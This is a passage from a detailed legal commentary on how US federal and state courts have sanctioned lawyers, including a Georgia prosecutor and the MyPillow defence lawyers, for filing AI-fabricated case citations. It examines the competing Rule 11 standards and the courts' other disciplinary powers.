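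Rodriguez places the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits between these positions. In *Hunter* (2002), *United National* (2001) and *Kaplan* (2003), those courts took the committee's comment to mean that the conduct must resemble contempt. Under this standard, a judge can punish deliberate indifference to obvious facts but not mere negligence. Gunder thinks every circuit except the Second uses this middle standard, but Rodriguez thinks most apply the ordinary objective test. If Gunder is right, a merely careless lawyer would escape these sanctions in most of the country, rather than in the much smaller part that Rodriguez's reading implies.

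Underhill has the better argument on the text. The majority's worry about discouraging lawyers is reasonable for a doubtful affidavit, but it has little force for fabricated cases, because no legitimate argument depends on a decision that does not exist.

The choice of standard can decide the outcome. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, used Google's Bard chatbot to find three cases and passed them to his own lawyer, David Schwartz, who cited them in a motion. All three were fake. Schwartz said he had assumed that another lawyer, whose skill he respected, had found them. In 2024 the New York judge accepted this, called it "extreme carelessness, not intentional bad faith", and imposed no sanction. In 2025 a federal judge in Louisiana, which is in the Fifth Circuit, sanctioned a lawyer who had also cited three fake cases.

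Even so, the Second Circuit's rule does not protect every lawyer who fails to check citations. Judges can infer bad faith from behaviour, and in *Mata* Castel counted LoDuca's failure to check as part of the bad faith. Gunder suspects that the standards may differ less in practice than as written.

### Gunder's argument against Rule 11

Gunder argued in 2024 that lawyers who trusted a chatbot by mistake would seldom be sanctioned under Rule 11. If the opponent gave notice, the embarrassed lawyer would withdraw the brief within 21 days and avoid any sanction. If the judge acted without a motion, most courts would require something like contempt or bad faith, which would exclude an honest mistake.

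She borrowed a classification by another law professor, Charles Yablon, that sorts Rule 11 violators by motive. "Tricksters" know that their claims are worthless, "Don Quixotes" sue for a cause, and "gamblers" file claims that are unlikely to succeed. All three have a reason to defend a bad filing. She put lawyers misled by AI among Yablon's "slackers", who fail to do the work and gain nothing by defending the filing.

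The early cases supported her argument. She found that federal district courts had declined to sanction lawyers in every AI case up to that point except *Mata*, where Judge Castel imposed sanctions mainly for the later cover-up.

Her prediction has since proved wrong. Rodriguez lists more than forty times federal judges have sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for AI hallucinations, and judges began most of the proceedings themselves. In February 2026 a federal judge in Ohio even found contempt. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that he fined two lawyers and referred them for discipline over repeated violations of Rule 11.

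One likely reason is that ignorance has become a weaker excuse. Gunder assumed that these lawyers did not know chatbots invent cases, which was believable in 2023. By February 2026 Elrod could write that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, it was "certainly no longer so". A lawyer who knows the risk and files unchecked text anyway looks more like someone deliberately indifferent to obvious facts than someone who made an honest mistake. Many lawyers have also made things worse by misleading the judge, which Gunder always thought courts could punish.

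Part of her argument still holds. Nobody knows how many lawyers have withdrawn false citations during the safe harbour, because those cases leave no sanctions order to count. Some judges still only warn lawyers, as one in California did after finding three nonexistent cases in a motion. Law Week Colorado's opinion piece *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that judges need only enforce the existing rule. Elrod likewise called the existing rules "well equipped" for AI cases, but she meant the rules as a whole, and the Fifth Circuit sanctioned Hersh without using Rule 11.

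### Powers outside Rule 11

Every federal court has an inherent power to punish people who deceive it or abuse its process. The Supreme Court held in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) that judges should ordinarily use the written rules if those are adequate, so a judge who uses inherent power instead usually explains why. The judge in *Fivehouse* did so because Rule 11 requires legal arguments to have support in law, and Renfer's did, even though his quotations were false. (The footnote on this point cites the wrong paragraph of Rule 11.) Other judges have used Rule 11 to punish invented quotations.

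Sanctions under a court's inherent power generally require bad faith or something close to it, and the judge in *Fivehouse* also required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than is usual in civil cases. Renfer said he had meant to check the brief but had not. The judge answered that Renfer had chosen to draft with AI and to have the result filed when anyone could foresee that it might contain fabrications. This reasoning would cover almost any lawyer who knowingly files unchecked AI text, but it would apply less easily to Schwartz, who did not know that Cohen's cases came from a chatbot.

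Judges may rely on several powers at once. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes *Heimkes*, in which the court found bad faith and sanctioned a lawyer under its inherent power, Rule 11 and Alabama's professional conduct rules.

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets courts make a lawyer who "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiplies the proceedings personally pay the resulting extra costs and fees. It suits a lawyer who keeps defending fake cases better than one who files a single bad brief. In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit stressed the word "multiplies" when it cancelled an award against Hersh's colleague Shawn Jaffer, because the false allegations in his lawsuit had come to light so early that he had not prolonged the case. Hersh's faulty brief, filed in Jaffer's appeal, cited a decision as reversing § 1927 sanctions when the court had upheld them. The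 lawyers in *Whiting* also misdescribed a § 1927 order. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), their appeal claimed that the trial judge had sanctioned them on his own initiative without notice, although the city had filed a motion expressly asking for sanctions.

Appeals courts can use Appellate Rule 38 to award damages and up to double costs for a frivolous appeal. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026), a lawyer who had cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT said she had not intended to mislead anyone. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned her anyway because the test under Rule 38 is objective, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains. The Sixth Circuit treated the fake citations in *Whiting* as "misconduct in arguing the appeal", a phrase quoted in the Sixth Circuit Appellate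 Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. Because Rule 38 provides only for costs and fees, the court also used its inherent power to go further, in a passage reproduced in EDRM's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* (2026).

Appellate Rule 46(c) is broader because it allows discipline, including fines, for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" or for breaking a court rule. The Fifth Circuit used it against Hersh. The Seventh Circuit applied the same standard in a case summarised by Municipal Minute (2026), a blog for local governments. The court sanctioned one lawyer, admonished the colleague who had written the brief, and referred the matter to the Illinois disciplinary commission. Bobb (2026) notes in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* that neither *Dec* nor *Farris*, the CoCounsel case, required bad faith.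 Appeals courts can therefore punish carelessness without resolving the dispute over Rule 11.

State courts have similar powers. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* copies the federal certification almost word for word. New York instead lets judges punish "frivolous" conduct, and a state appeals court first applied this rule to AI in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* (2026), a mortgage dispute. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) recounts that the bank noticed six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief and asked for sanctions. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting errors and kept citing fake cases. The court counted at least 23 across five documents, more than half of them filed after the bank's warning. It fined the lawyer and the borrower.

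### Professional duties and regulatory referral

A regulatory referral reports a lawyer's conduct to the body that licenses or disciplines lawyers, which can suspend or disbar them. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit referred a lawyer to its grievance panel for citing a case that ChatGPT had made up. She had asked ChatGPT for a case after her own search found none to support her argument. The court also held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist.

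Disciplinary bodies apply each state's rules of professional conduct, which are mostly based on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. The duty of competence includes keeping up with the risks and benefits of relevant technology. The duty of candour forbids knowingly making false statements to a court. Lawyers who manage others must also supervise junior lawyers and staff.

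In July 2024 the ABA applied these existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. According to Rovini's summary, lawyers must understand what an AI tool can and cannot do and independently verify its output before relying on it in client work or a court filing. The ABA did not propose a general requirement to disclose AI use.

The duties of competence and supervision cover carelessness better than the duty of candour does, because a lawyer who sincerely believes a fake case is real has not knowingly lied about it. That changes once the lawyer learns the case is fake. Elrod wrote that if Hersh had discovered her errors before the judges did, she should have told the court immediately and asked to file a corrected brief. In North Carolina, the head of Renfer's office responded to the order to show cause by telling his staff to verify every quotation "with your eyes" in a real source.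 He also required every lawyer there to take two courses on professional conduct.

### What courts expect of the other side

Since 2025 some judges have also criticised lawyers for failing to notice their opponents' fake cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the September 2025 ruling against the California lawyer who had ChatGPT "enhance" his briefs. The court agreed that his appeal was frivolous but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fabricated citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order to show cause.

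In November 2025 a Minneapolis judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases. The judge did not sanction the lawyer, because he had cited no fake cases himself. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit similarly criticized the government's lawyers for missing the two nonexistent cases, saying this "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than the conduct of the lawyer who cited them.

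Commentators disagree about how much to read into that sentence. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) describes courts as moving towards an obligation to catch an opponent's hallucinations, while the National Law Review notes that the judges created no formal duty. The narrower reading seems right, because the fake cases in *Dec* supported a point that both sides accepted, so the government had little reason to look them up, and the court did not penalize the government's lawyers.

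A California appeals court went furthest in March 2026, in a dispute between former partners over their dog. The woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The man's lawyer did not notice and included both in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The man appealed because the order relied on fake cases, but the appeals court held that he had forfeited that argument. However, his lawyer had not only missed the other side's error but also put the cases before the judge herself.

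Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate for missing another person's mistake would be a "slippery slope". Rule 11 covers what a lawyer presents to the court, and the duty of candour covers what they say to it, so neither obviously applies to such a lawyer. But Wilkinson accepts that a disappointed judge may refuse the lawyer the relief they request, as happened in *Noland*.

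The safe harbour complicates matters for a lawyer who finds a fake case in an opponent's filing. To seek sanctions and fees under Rule 11, the lawyer must give the opponent 21 days to withdraw the filing, while judges increasingly want to hear about fake cases at once. The lawyer can tell the judge in their next brief, as Fivehouse did, but if the opponent then withdraws the filing in time, the lawyer can no longer recover their costs under Rule 11.

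## The MyPillow lawyers, fined twice in one case

Eric Coomer, a former executive of the voting machine company Dominion Voting Systems, sued Mike Lindell for defamation in April 2022. He also sued MyPillow, the bedding company Lindell runs, and Frankspeech, the online media platform Lindell founded. Lindell had accused Coomer of helping to rig the 2020 presidential election. The accusation came from Joseph Oltmann, who claimed that Coomer had said on an "Antifa conference call" that he had made sure Donald Trump would not win. Coomer alleged that the accusations led to credible death threats and drove him out of the elections industry, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned for fake case citations*.

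In June 2025 a federal jury in Colorado awarded Coomer $2.3 million. It found that Lindell had defamed him in two statements. It held Frankspeech liable for those two and for a third, made by another speaker at an event Frankspeech streamed. The jury cleared MyPillow, the only other defendant, of every claim.

### The brief of February 2025

Before the trial, Coomer asked Judge Nina Wang to keep evidence from the jury, including police video, his social media posts and his history of mental health treatment. Lindell's lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff of Virginia and Jennifer DeMaster of Wisconsin, opposed the request on February 25, 2025, in the 17-page *Defendants' Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion in Limine* (2025). Both lawyers signed it.

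In *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Wang identified nearly thirty defective citations in the brief, including at least three to cases that did not exist. To argue that the jury should hear about Coomer's earlier emotional difficulties, the lawyers cited *Perkins v. Federal Fruit & Produce Co.*, 945 F.3d 1242, as a 2019 Tenth Circuit decision. Tenth Circuit rulings bind federal judges in Colorado, but the citation leads to a Ninth Circuit case about false claims for government money. A real Colorado ruling called *Perkins v. Federal Fruit & Produce*, from 2013, appears in volume 945 of a different series, but it does not support the lawyers' point.

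Other citations were to real cases but named the wrong court. The lawyers attributed *Ginter v. Northwestern Mutual*, a ruling by a Kentucky trial court, to the federal trial court in Colorado, and *United States v. Hassan*, a Fourth Circuit decision, to the Tenth Circuit. They also quoted words that do not appear in the cited decisions.

Wang raised all this at a pretrial conference on April 21. When she went through Kachouroff's citations, he said that he might have paraphrased one case and "put quotes by mistake", that he had given the citation checking to someone else, later identified as DeMaster, and that the document might be a draft. Eventually Wang asked him directly whether generative AI had produced the brief. He answered that he had written an outline and a draft himself, "and then we ran it through AI". He admitted that he had not checked the citations afterwards and that he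 had known Rule 11 still applied.

Two days later Wang ordered the lawyers to explain why she should not sanction them, along with Kachouroff's firm and the clients, and why she should not refer both lawyers for discipline. She also told them to state under oath whether the clients had approved the use of AI. She doubted that Kachouroff had written his own draft first, because so many citations were wrong.

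### The wrong-draft explanation

Kachouroff and DeMaster replied on April 25 in their *Response to Show Cause Order and Motion for Leave to Correct Filing* (2025). They blamed "human error," saying DeMaster had filed an early draft instead of the checked final version, which they attached.

DeMaster explained in *Declaration of Jennifer DeMaster* (2025) how the unedited brief was filed. Kachouroff was in Mexico with a poor internet connection, so they agreed on the edits by phone. DeMaster meant to enter them in the master file but entered them in a copy. Kachouroff then found he could not file the brief because he had not paid the court's annual dues and his account did not work. DeMaster filed it for him and chose the master file, which had none of the edits.

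In *Declaration of Christopher Kachouroff* (2025), Kachouroff complained that it was "unfair" of Wang to question him rapidly about a document that clearly confused him. He wrote that with some warning, he would have found the errors and withdrawn the brief. Wang replied that Rule 11 did not entitle him to a warning. He also said that he used AI to test the structure and logic of arguments and did not rely on it to find cases, and that he had never heard the phrase "generative artificial intelligence" before. Wang noted that he had not asked what it meant when she used it in court.

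Wang compared the lawyers' story with their drafts and emails and set out the results on July 7 in *Order* (2025). On the afternoon before the filing, DeMaster had emailed Kachouroff a document with "final revisions" in its name. This was the version he swore he had printed and closely reviewed. It was substantially the same as the filed brief and cited the same three nonexistent cases. DeMaster had run her Westlaw citation report on this document too, so the report was not evidence that anyone had checked the supposedly correct version. No email or other message from February showed the two lawyers exchanging that version.

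The "correct" version had "District of Cite District" where the court's name should have been. DeMaster said she had filled in the name only in the wrong file, in a last six-minute edit, but the document she had emailed the day before already named Colorado. An appendix dated the changes to April 24 and 25, two months after the filing and immediately after Wang's order. Wang assumed the lawyers would call the dates a typing error. The "correct" version also called the plaintiff "Dr. Coomer", although Kachouroff had argued at the hearing that the title improperly boosted Coomer's credibility.

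The two sworn statements were also hard to reconcile. Kachouroff wrote that he and DeMaster had not relied on AI for legal research. DeMaster wrote that Kachouroff had told her during editing that some citations were "likely from AI drafts" and that he wanted them deleted. If she is right, both lawyers suspected the citations before the brief was filed.

Kachouroff called the brief "a clear deviation" from his usual practice. Wang answered that a week after her order to show cause, the same lawyers had filed corrections to two briefs in a Wisconsin case, *Pelishek v. City of Sheboygan*. Those briefs had also cited nonexistent cases. Kachouroff told the ABA Journal he had found the Wisconsin errors by rechecking all his briefs, and that nobody should fault him for correcting them. That is fair, since judges want such errors corrected promptly, but the Wisconsin errors still make it hard to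 believe that the Colorado brief was a one-off.

The lawyers' contradictions and lack of supporting evidence left Wang unpersuaded that the "correct" version was ready to file on February 25. She did not find that they had written it after the hearing. LawSnap's *Judge Fines Lindell Lawyer $5K for 2nd False Case Citation* overstates her finding by reporting that metadata disproved their story. Even if she had believed them, the "correct" version would have been a problem, because it still credited *Hassan* to the Tenth Circuit and contained two errors that she had not mentioned at the hearing.

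### The first fines

Wang held that both lawyers had violated Rule 11 by unreasonably certifying that existing law supported the brief. She made no finding of bad faith. She fined Kachouroff and his firm, McSweeney Cynkar & Kachouroff, $3,000 jointly, and fined DeMaster another $3,000. The firm shared the penalty because Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Wang called these fines the "least severe sanction adequate to deter and punish" the lawyers. She did not refer either of them for discipline.

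Wang did not fine the clients, explaining that Kachouroff had confirmed he never told them about the "myriad of AI tools" he used, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Kachouroff told the ABA Journal that he would appeal and that he deserved an admonishment at most. He said that he had no idea how the false citations got into the brief, but that AI must have suggested cases during a search.

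### A real case from the wrong court

The next false citation came a month after the fines. Coomer had asked Wang to increase the punitive damages against Frankspeech, which the jury had set at $300,000. Law360's *Coomer v. Lindell et al* dates Frankspeech's opposition to August 6, 2025, and puts the requested increase at $4.4 million. Frankspeech's lawyers wrote on the first page that the Tenth Circuit had recognised in *Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta* that the jury's decision on punitive damages was "entitled to finality".

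*Capital Solutions* is a real case, and the lawyers gave the right volume and page. But a federal trial judge in Kansas decided it in 2010, and nobody appealed it to the Tenth Circuit. Wang explained in *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026) that any lawyer would understand this from the citation to the Federal Supplement, a series that prints trial court decisions. The error matters because a Kansas trial judge's ruling does not bind Wang.

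The lawyers also misdescribed the ruling. A Kansas statute lets the jury decide whether to award punitive damages but has the judge set the amount. Before the trial in *Capital Solutions*, the Kansas judge held that the constitutional right to a jury trial entitled the plaintiff to have the jury set the amount as well. Frankspeech needed authority on a different question, whether a judge may change the amount after the verdict. It relied on the Reexamination Clause of the Seventh Amendment, which limits courts' power to re-examine facts tried by a jury. The Kansas judge had expressly not relied on that clause, and the Supreme Court held in *Cooper Industries* (2001) that the size of a punitive award is not such a fact.

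Some press reports got this wrong. The Gazette's *Federal judge proposes sanctions against Mike Lindell's lawyers for continued fake citations* said on April 1, 2026, that the cited case "did not exist", although it also quotes Wang's sentence about a trial court case credited to the Tenth Circuit. The Tenth Circuit never issued such a decision, but a reader who looked up the citation would have found the Kansas ruling, so the citation was false but the case was not fabricated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* accurately calls the error a mis-citation.

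Wang expressly declined to adopt Frankspeech's reading of the Reexamination Clause, but she still refused to increase the damages. One of her reasons was that the jury had already considered several of the statements Coomer complained about and had not found them defamatory.

In the same order, dated March 25, 2026, she wrote that her earlier sanctions appeared to have had "little, if any, remedial impact". She gave Kachouroff, DeMaster and Frankspeech until April 8 to explain why they should not jointly pay $5,000, and why she should not refer the two lawyers to the bars of Virginia and Wisconsin. When Kaste reported on the case for NPR in early April, the two $3,000 fines from July 2025 were in effect, but the second penalty had only been proposed.

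### The second fine and the question of AI

Kachouroff conceded that he had made a "real error", according to Wang's final ruling, excerpted in Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*. He said that he did not know how it had happened, that he had checked the citations, that the error was minor, and that the legal principle was sound. Wang rejected the last two points. She wrote that passing off a trial court's decision as binding was a material error, and that he still maintained that *Capital Solutions* supported his argument after she had pointed him to *Cooper Industries*.

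She did not find that AI had produced the error, but she wrote that she had "a significant amount of skepticism" that human error alone was to blame, for several reasons. The brief named the Tenth Circuit twice in one sentence, once in the text and once in the citation. The error also resembled those in the 2025 brief, which gave the correct volume and page numbers for *Ginter* and *Hassan* but the wrong courts. Kachouroff's account had changed, too. In 2025 he had insisted that he did not rely on AI to find cases, but he now wrote that the new mistake was not "the same type of AI generated error" as the old one.

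The repetition is weaker evidence than Wang suggests, because a lawyer who wrongly believed that the case came from the Tenth Circuit would have written so in both places. The resemblance to *Ginter* and *Hassan* is better evidence, though not proof. Keckley (2026), in *Mike Lindell's Atty Sanctioned Again For False Case Citation*, reported for Law360 that Kachouroff attributed the mistake to human error and not AI. In his sworn denial, however, he said he had used no generative AI program to create the brief "with the exception of Westlaw", which he had used for legal research. His own account therefore leaves open the possibility that an AI tool on Westlaw supplied the citation.

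Wang did not have to decide how the mistake arose, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry either way. The citation was the only one in the first paragraph of the first page, and even a brief look would have exposed the error. She fined Kachouroff $5,000, and LawSnap reports that his firm is liable too. LawSnap dates the fine to May 8, 2026, the day Law360 covered it, but Reason calls it "Thursday's decision", which would make it May 7. Wang decided against referring Kachouroff to the Virginia bar because he told her that he had largely stepped back from trial work for health reasons and did not intend to return.

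DeMaster, Lindell and Frankspeech escaped the second penalty. LawSnap gives no reason, and Reason's extract omits that part of the ruling, so any explanation is partly guesswork. DeMaster's withdrawal from the case in December 2025 cannot fully explain it, because Wang had written in March that the withdrawal was "of no moment", since DeMaster had signed the August brief and Rule 11 applies to a lawyer's conduct at the time of filing. DeMaster was probably spared because Kachouroff called the error his own and said that he had checked the citations this time, whereas in February 2025 that had been DeMaster's job. Frankspeech had a stronger defence, because Rule 11 bars judges from fining represented clients for legal arguments that existing law does not support.

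## The Clayton County prosecutor and false citations in court orders

In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor's false citations became part of a ruling when the trial judge signed an order containing them. By contrast, Judge Wang looked up the MyPillow lawyers' citations and found the errors herself.

In May 2019, Hannah Payne, then 21, saw a pickup truck run a red light in the Atlanta suburbs, hit a semi-trailer and drive away. She called 911 but ignored the dispatchers' instructions to stay where she was. She followed the driver, 62-year-old Kenneth Herring, for about a mile, blocked his truck with her own vehicle and fatally shot him. A jury convicted her of murder in December 2023, and she is serving life in prison plus 13 years.

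Payne asked for a new trial, saying that her first lawyer, Matthew Tucker, had defended her incompetently. He never argued that she was making a citizen's arrest or protecting other motorists. In Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026), her appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, says that Tucker wrongly believed the law on defending others covered only people the defendant knew. Her request therefore depended largely on whether Tucker had researched the law.

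### How the citations got into the order

Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request on the state's behalf. She had practised law for 22 years without being disciplined. She used AI software to draft her brief and did not check the cases it supplied. She also used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge, and some of the false citations appeared in both documents.

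A proposed order is a draft ruling that a party's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. A judge may ask the winning side for a draft, or ask both sides and choose between them. The other side can usually object to the wording, and the judge can change anything before signing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders. This saves time for judges with many cases and little research help.

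Once a judge signs an order, it is the court's decision, whoever wrote it. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt the winning party's draft word for word, but it held that the factual findings in such a ruling are still the court's own.

A judge can edit a finished draft extensively without opening any of the cases it cites, and so may not discover that one does not exist. Writing the ruling from scratch would usually reveal this, because judges usually open a case before describing it. The citations in a draft may also look more reliable than they are, because the judge has already seen them in the brief and the other side has not challenged them.

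Judge Jewel Scott signed the order denying Payne a new trial on September 12, 2025. Leslie's draft was 37 pages long, and the signed order was 33. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* compared the two and found the same number of citations in each. If someone in the judge's chambers shortened the draft, they left the false citations in.

Georgia's trial judges had received a warning ten weeks earlier, when the Georgia Court of Appeals decided *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). In that divorce case, a woman asked the trial court to set aside the final judgment because her husband had not properly notified her of the lawsuit. The trial judge refused, in an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. On appeal, the woman pointed out that the order relied on two fictitious cases. The Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised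 the husband's lawyer.

### Peterson's questions

Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, where Leslie filed another brief in December 2025. The justices heard the case on March 18, 2026. After both lawyers finished their arguments, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that Scott's order cited at least five cases that did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the points they were cited for, and three of those included invented quotations.

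Peterson asked whether the state had supplied these citations, and Leslie said she did not believe so. "I did prepare an order. That order was revised," she told him. Peterson replied that the nonexistent cases were also in her first brief opposing a new trial. She said she was not aware of that and offered to look into it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026).

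Leslie's boss, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, told the Atlanta television station WSB-TV that nobody had revised the order. The different page counts suggest that Leslie may have been right that it was revised in some way, but a revision would not explain the false citations, since Scott could hardly have added cases that were already in Leslie's brief.

Fleischman, the defence lawyer, had the most reason to attack the false citations, but he missed them too. He apologised to the justices and said he sometimes does not read every case in an opponent's brief. Neither the prosecutor who filed the citations nor the judge who signed the order containing them had noticed they were false.

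Peterson had separately described the harm from lawyers' false citations as "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them" (*Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). He is right that a judge who reads the cases can stop a fabricated one from affecting the result, but Payne's case lacked that protection. Finding a fabricated case also takes up the judge's time.

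### The admission and the apology

Two days after the hearing, the court gave the state ten days to explain nine citations in Scott's order. It also demanded the state's communications with the trial court about the draft.

Leslie answered on March 27 with a brief and a sworn statement. She wrote that she had used AI for "expanded legal research" and had not independently verified the cases it generated. She had wanted to explain the legal principles in more detail, according to Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* (2026). She promised to verify every citation in future and have a colleague or qualified staff member check them again.

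She also identified twelve more AI-generated citations in her trial court filings that did not support her arguments, and withdrew nine authorities from her December brief to the Supreme Court. The Georgia Supreme Court found that one of the twelve, *Bryant v. State*, appeared not to exist, and that she had missed another case, *Hamm v. State*, which is real but does not support the point she cited it for. That brought the total in the trial court documents to at least 22.

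Leslie maintained that the state's position did not depend solely on the false authorities and that valid precedent and the trial record supported it. That may be true, but Scott's order relied on both real and false authorities, and readers cannot tell from it how she would have ruled on the real ones alone.

In a letter to Peterson the same day, Mosley (2026) said she had "watched in dismay" as a member of her team violated the office's ethical standards. She had suspended Leslie, put her on a performance plan and filed a grievance with the State Bar of Georgia, which regulates the state's lawyers. Mosley added that the facts and the law still supported Payne's conviction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted Fleischman's response: "With respect, how would you know?" He said the state had not researched any real cases.

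Mosley's accounts of her office's AI policy seem inconsistent. She told WSB-TV that Leslie had broken "a clear policy that AI should not be used". But she wrote to Peterson that the office was expanding its internet and social media policies "to specifically address the use of artificial intelligence", which suggests that they had not done so before. The policy she described to WSB-TV may have been an unwritten ban, or a general rule that she thought covered AI.

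Payne's lawyers also asked the justices to make clear that the state must give the defense any message from Mosley to the trial court, including an apology for the proposed order. Mosley had told the defense that "an apology is not substantive". Lawyers generally may not discuss a pending case with the judge without the other side's knowledge, so the defense had good reason to want to read the message. The justices granted the request.

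### The ruling of May 5

The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. Before she can petition for reinstatement, she must complete 12 hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI, on top of what Georgia normally requires of lawyers. Leslie had broken the court's Rule 7, which requires lawyers to check their filings carefully for truthfulness and accuracy. Justice Benjamin Land wrote that the court has no rule against the responsible use of AI.

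The suspension covers only one court, while an assistant district attorney does much of her work in the trial courts. The State Bar can affect far more of Leslie's career, and the justices said their ruling should not influence any Bar decision.

The justices also admonished the district attorney's office, over two dissents. Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) quotes Justice Shawn Ellen LaGrua's view that Mosley's discipline of Leslie and promised policies were "more than sufficient". LaGrua also argued that an elected district attorney must be able to trust her staff. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, and that every district attorney in Georgia is elected. The majority's argument is stronger, because Leslie filed the briefs on the office's behalf. Kachouroff's firm had to share his first fine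 in the MyPillow case for a similar reason.

The court then vacated Scott's order and told her to write a new one. The new order must contain no fictitious or misattributed citations, and neither side's lawyers may prepare it. The justices also said they "strongly encourage" all trial judges in the state to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to write them. This advice is not binding, and it does not tell judges to look up every case cited in a draft, the only check that would reliably have exposed Leslie's citations.

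The court did not criticise Scott directly, but it said its ruling should not affect any proceedings by the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which investigates complaints against Georgia's judges.

The ruling gave Payne limited relief. The justices did not decide whether Tucker had defended her incompetently, so she stays in prison while the trial court reconsiders the question. Fleischman complained that his client would spend "months or years more in prison" because of the state's mistake, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). His complaint is fair, but the alternatives also had drawbacks. Upholding the order would have left false law in a murder ruling, and granting a new trial as a penalty would have put Herring's family through a second trial that Payne might not be entitled to.

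Payne still fared better than the man in the California dog dispute, who forfeited his objection to fake cases that his own lawyer had put in the draft order.

### Georgia after the ruling

A similar order reached the Georgia Court of Appeals within weeks. In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided on June 10, the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the trial court's order, which contained a hallucinated error. The appeals court called this "regrettable" (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). Berman adds that judges have previously signed litigant-drafted orders containing hallucinated authorities.

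Some trial judges have since changed their procedures. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Ellerbe, 2026) set rules for AI use and the certification of citations in every case before Judge Ellerbe. Emadi (2026) did the same in July, in an order with the same title. Both judges expressly included proposed orders. A rule that mentioned only briefs and motions might not have covered the proposed order, which did the most damage in Payne's case.

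In October, the judges of nearby Cherokee County cited her case when they began requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose AI use and certify their citations. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reports that the requirement applies even to people who use AI only to review a filing.

The Prosecuting Attorneys' Council of Georgia has been less restrictive. Its head, Pete Skandalakis, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the council urges care with AI but does not advise against using it, and that AI is already a major part of the legal research platforms lawyers use. The council plans more training in appellate writing.

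Leslie's six months ended in early November, but her suspension continues until the court accepts her petition. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report of her reinstatement, a State Bar decision, or a new ruling on Payne's request.

### Other criminal cases

At least one other American prosecutor had this problem before Leslie. In 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that one of his prosecutors had used AI to prepare a filing that contained an inaccurate citation, and said the office had withdrawn the filing. Defence lawyers accused the office of similar errors in other criminal cases. Rudy Renfer, the government lawyer in *Fivehouse*, worked in a federal prosecutor's office, although his false quotations were in a civil case. The Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales has also had this problem.

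These errors are especially concerning because a prosecutor's filing can help keep someone in prison. Defendants depend on their lawyers to catch the errors, but many of those lawyers are publicly funded and have little time to look up every case.

A defence lawyer's AI errors can also harm the client, as in *Farris*, where the defendant needed a new lawyer partway through the appeal. AI tools can invent facts as well as law. A 2026 appeal brief in New Mexico contained invented witnesses, which a search of a case-law database would not expose. A reader has to compare the brief with the trial record to find them.

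### Errors that began in judges' chambers

Scott's false citations came from a lawyer. In 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with errors that their own staff had introduced.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused in June to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. He withdrew the opinion after the company's lawyer wrote to him in July that it misstated the outcomes of several cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them.

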